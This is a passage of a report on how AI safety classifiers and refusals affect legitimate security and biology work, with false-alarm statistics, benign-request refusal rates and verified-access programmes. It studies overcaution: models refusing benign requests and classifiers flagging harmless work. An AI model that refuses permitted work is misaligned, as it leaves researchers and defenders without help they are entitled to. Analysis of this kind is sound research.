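Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%. Most of this traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how false alarms affect the people most likely to encounter them. Suppose one exchange in 500 is legitimate work close to the forbidden subject, and the system flags a quarter of those and nothing else. The overall rate would be 0.05%, but researchers in the field would have about a quarter of their exchanges on the subject flagged.

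Google's developers choose the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. This suits the average user but gives security professionals less protection from false alarms.

Some other figures come closer to measuring the effect on legitimate requests in a sensitive field. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reports the results.

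| Measured by | What was measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Real traffic flagged | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Benign biology requests that Astra refused, without separate filters | 2.2% |
| SecureBio | Benign biology requests that Astra refused, with safeguards | 4.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Benign security requests without full help, eight models | 0.5% |

In both biology tests, Astra refused a larger share of benign requests than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 1.1% in OpenAI's test and 1% in SecureBio's. Astra also refused more of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, 82.9% compared with Sol's 66.2%. These figures alone don't show whether Astra distinguishes the two kinds of request better or is simply stricter.

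Only the last row comes from outsiders who published their own results, and it covers just 25 clearly benign requests, each sent to eight models. Ambiguous requests were blocked more often. OpenAI's filters blocked 10 of the 50 that Yang and colleagues sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can say how many of those blocks were mistakes, because the experts chose the requests because they were ambiguous.

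The public figures on how often Claude Opus 5's classifiers trigger are mostly relative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the model, released in July 2026, has classifiers that trigger 85% less often than before. It also cites a fall in the trigger rate from 42% to 5% on the FrontierBench benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never triggered. Such a large drop suggests that the earlier classifiers reacted to a lot of harmless work, but it doesn't give the current false-alarm rate for security professionals.

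### Answers that depend on less trust

Developers have several options between a full answer and a refusal. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI rerouted suspicious traffic from an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to a less capable one instead of blocking it. This still gave legitimate users some help while limiting how much wrongdoers got.

OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends narrowing a request after it is blocked. It advises security professionals to ask about preventing or repairing a problem and to leave out attack details that their purpose doesn't require. The page also says that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. The two pieces of advice are consistent if the narrower request asks for different information that would be safe to give anyone.

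According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Anthropic's Opus 5 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, the finished files that a software maker distributes. People who have the source code are more likely to be working on their own software, so the type of code in a request is rough evidence of whether the user is authorised. But anyone can download open-source code, and a defender may have to examine a program whose maker has never released its source.

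### Verified access

If the text of a request cannot establish authorisation, the operator can check it separately. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets defenders have some of the Opus 5 blocks lifted. It has also released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to their system card, both have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public form, has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted partners who protect critical software can use Mythos 5.

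Organisations and individuals doing security work can apply to OpenAI for a form of access called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's own tests on defensive tasks, Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These figures measure completed tasks, not how often individual requests were blocked.

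OpenAI deliberately restricts this kind of help because an attacker could ask for the same demonstration, so the low rates under standard access are not necessarily detector errors. In the example of the 1,000 senders, this policy means refusing all of them and then letting some of the 970 identify themselves. Verified users also face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI cites as evidence that the access remains limited to its intended scope.

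Verification supplies part of Schwarz's context C, but does not reveal intent, and an intruder may take over a verified user's account. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks it plans for. It requires individual members to turn on stronger account security for Daybreak Blue and continues to monitor verified users. It also uses account information to make Astra refuse more dual-use requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

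Verification also changes how likely it is that an unverified sender means harm. Suppose 400 of the 970 harmless senders obtain verified access, along with 2 of the 30 harmful ones. Of the 598 who remain, 28 mean harm, so the share has risen from 3% to 4.7%, which strengthens the case for refusing them all. But the other 570 have legitimate reasons to ask, and some of them may be unable to verify themselves because OpenAI restricts access in countries it considers high-risk.
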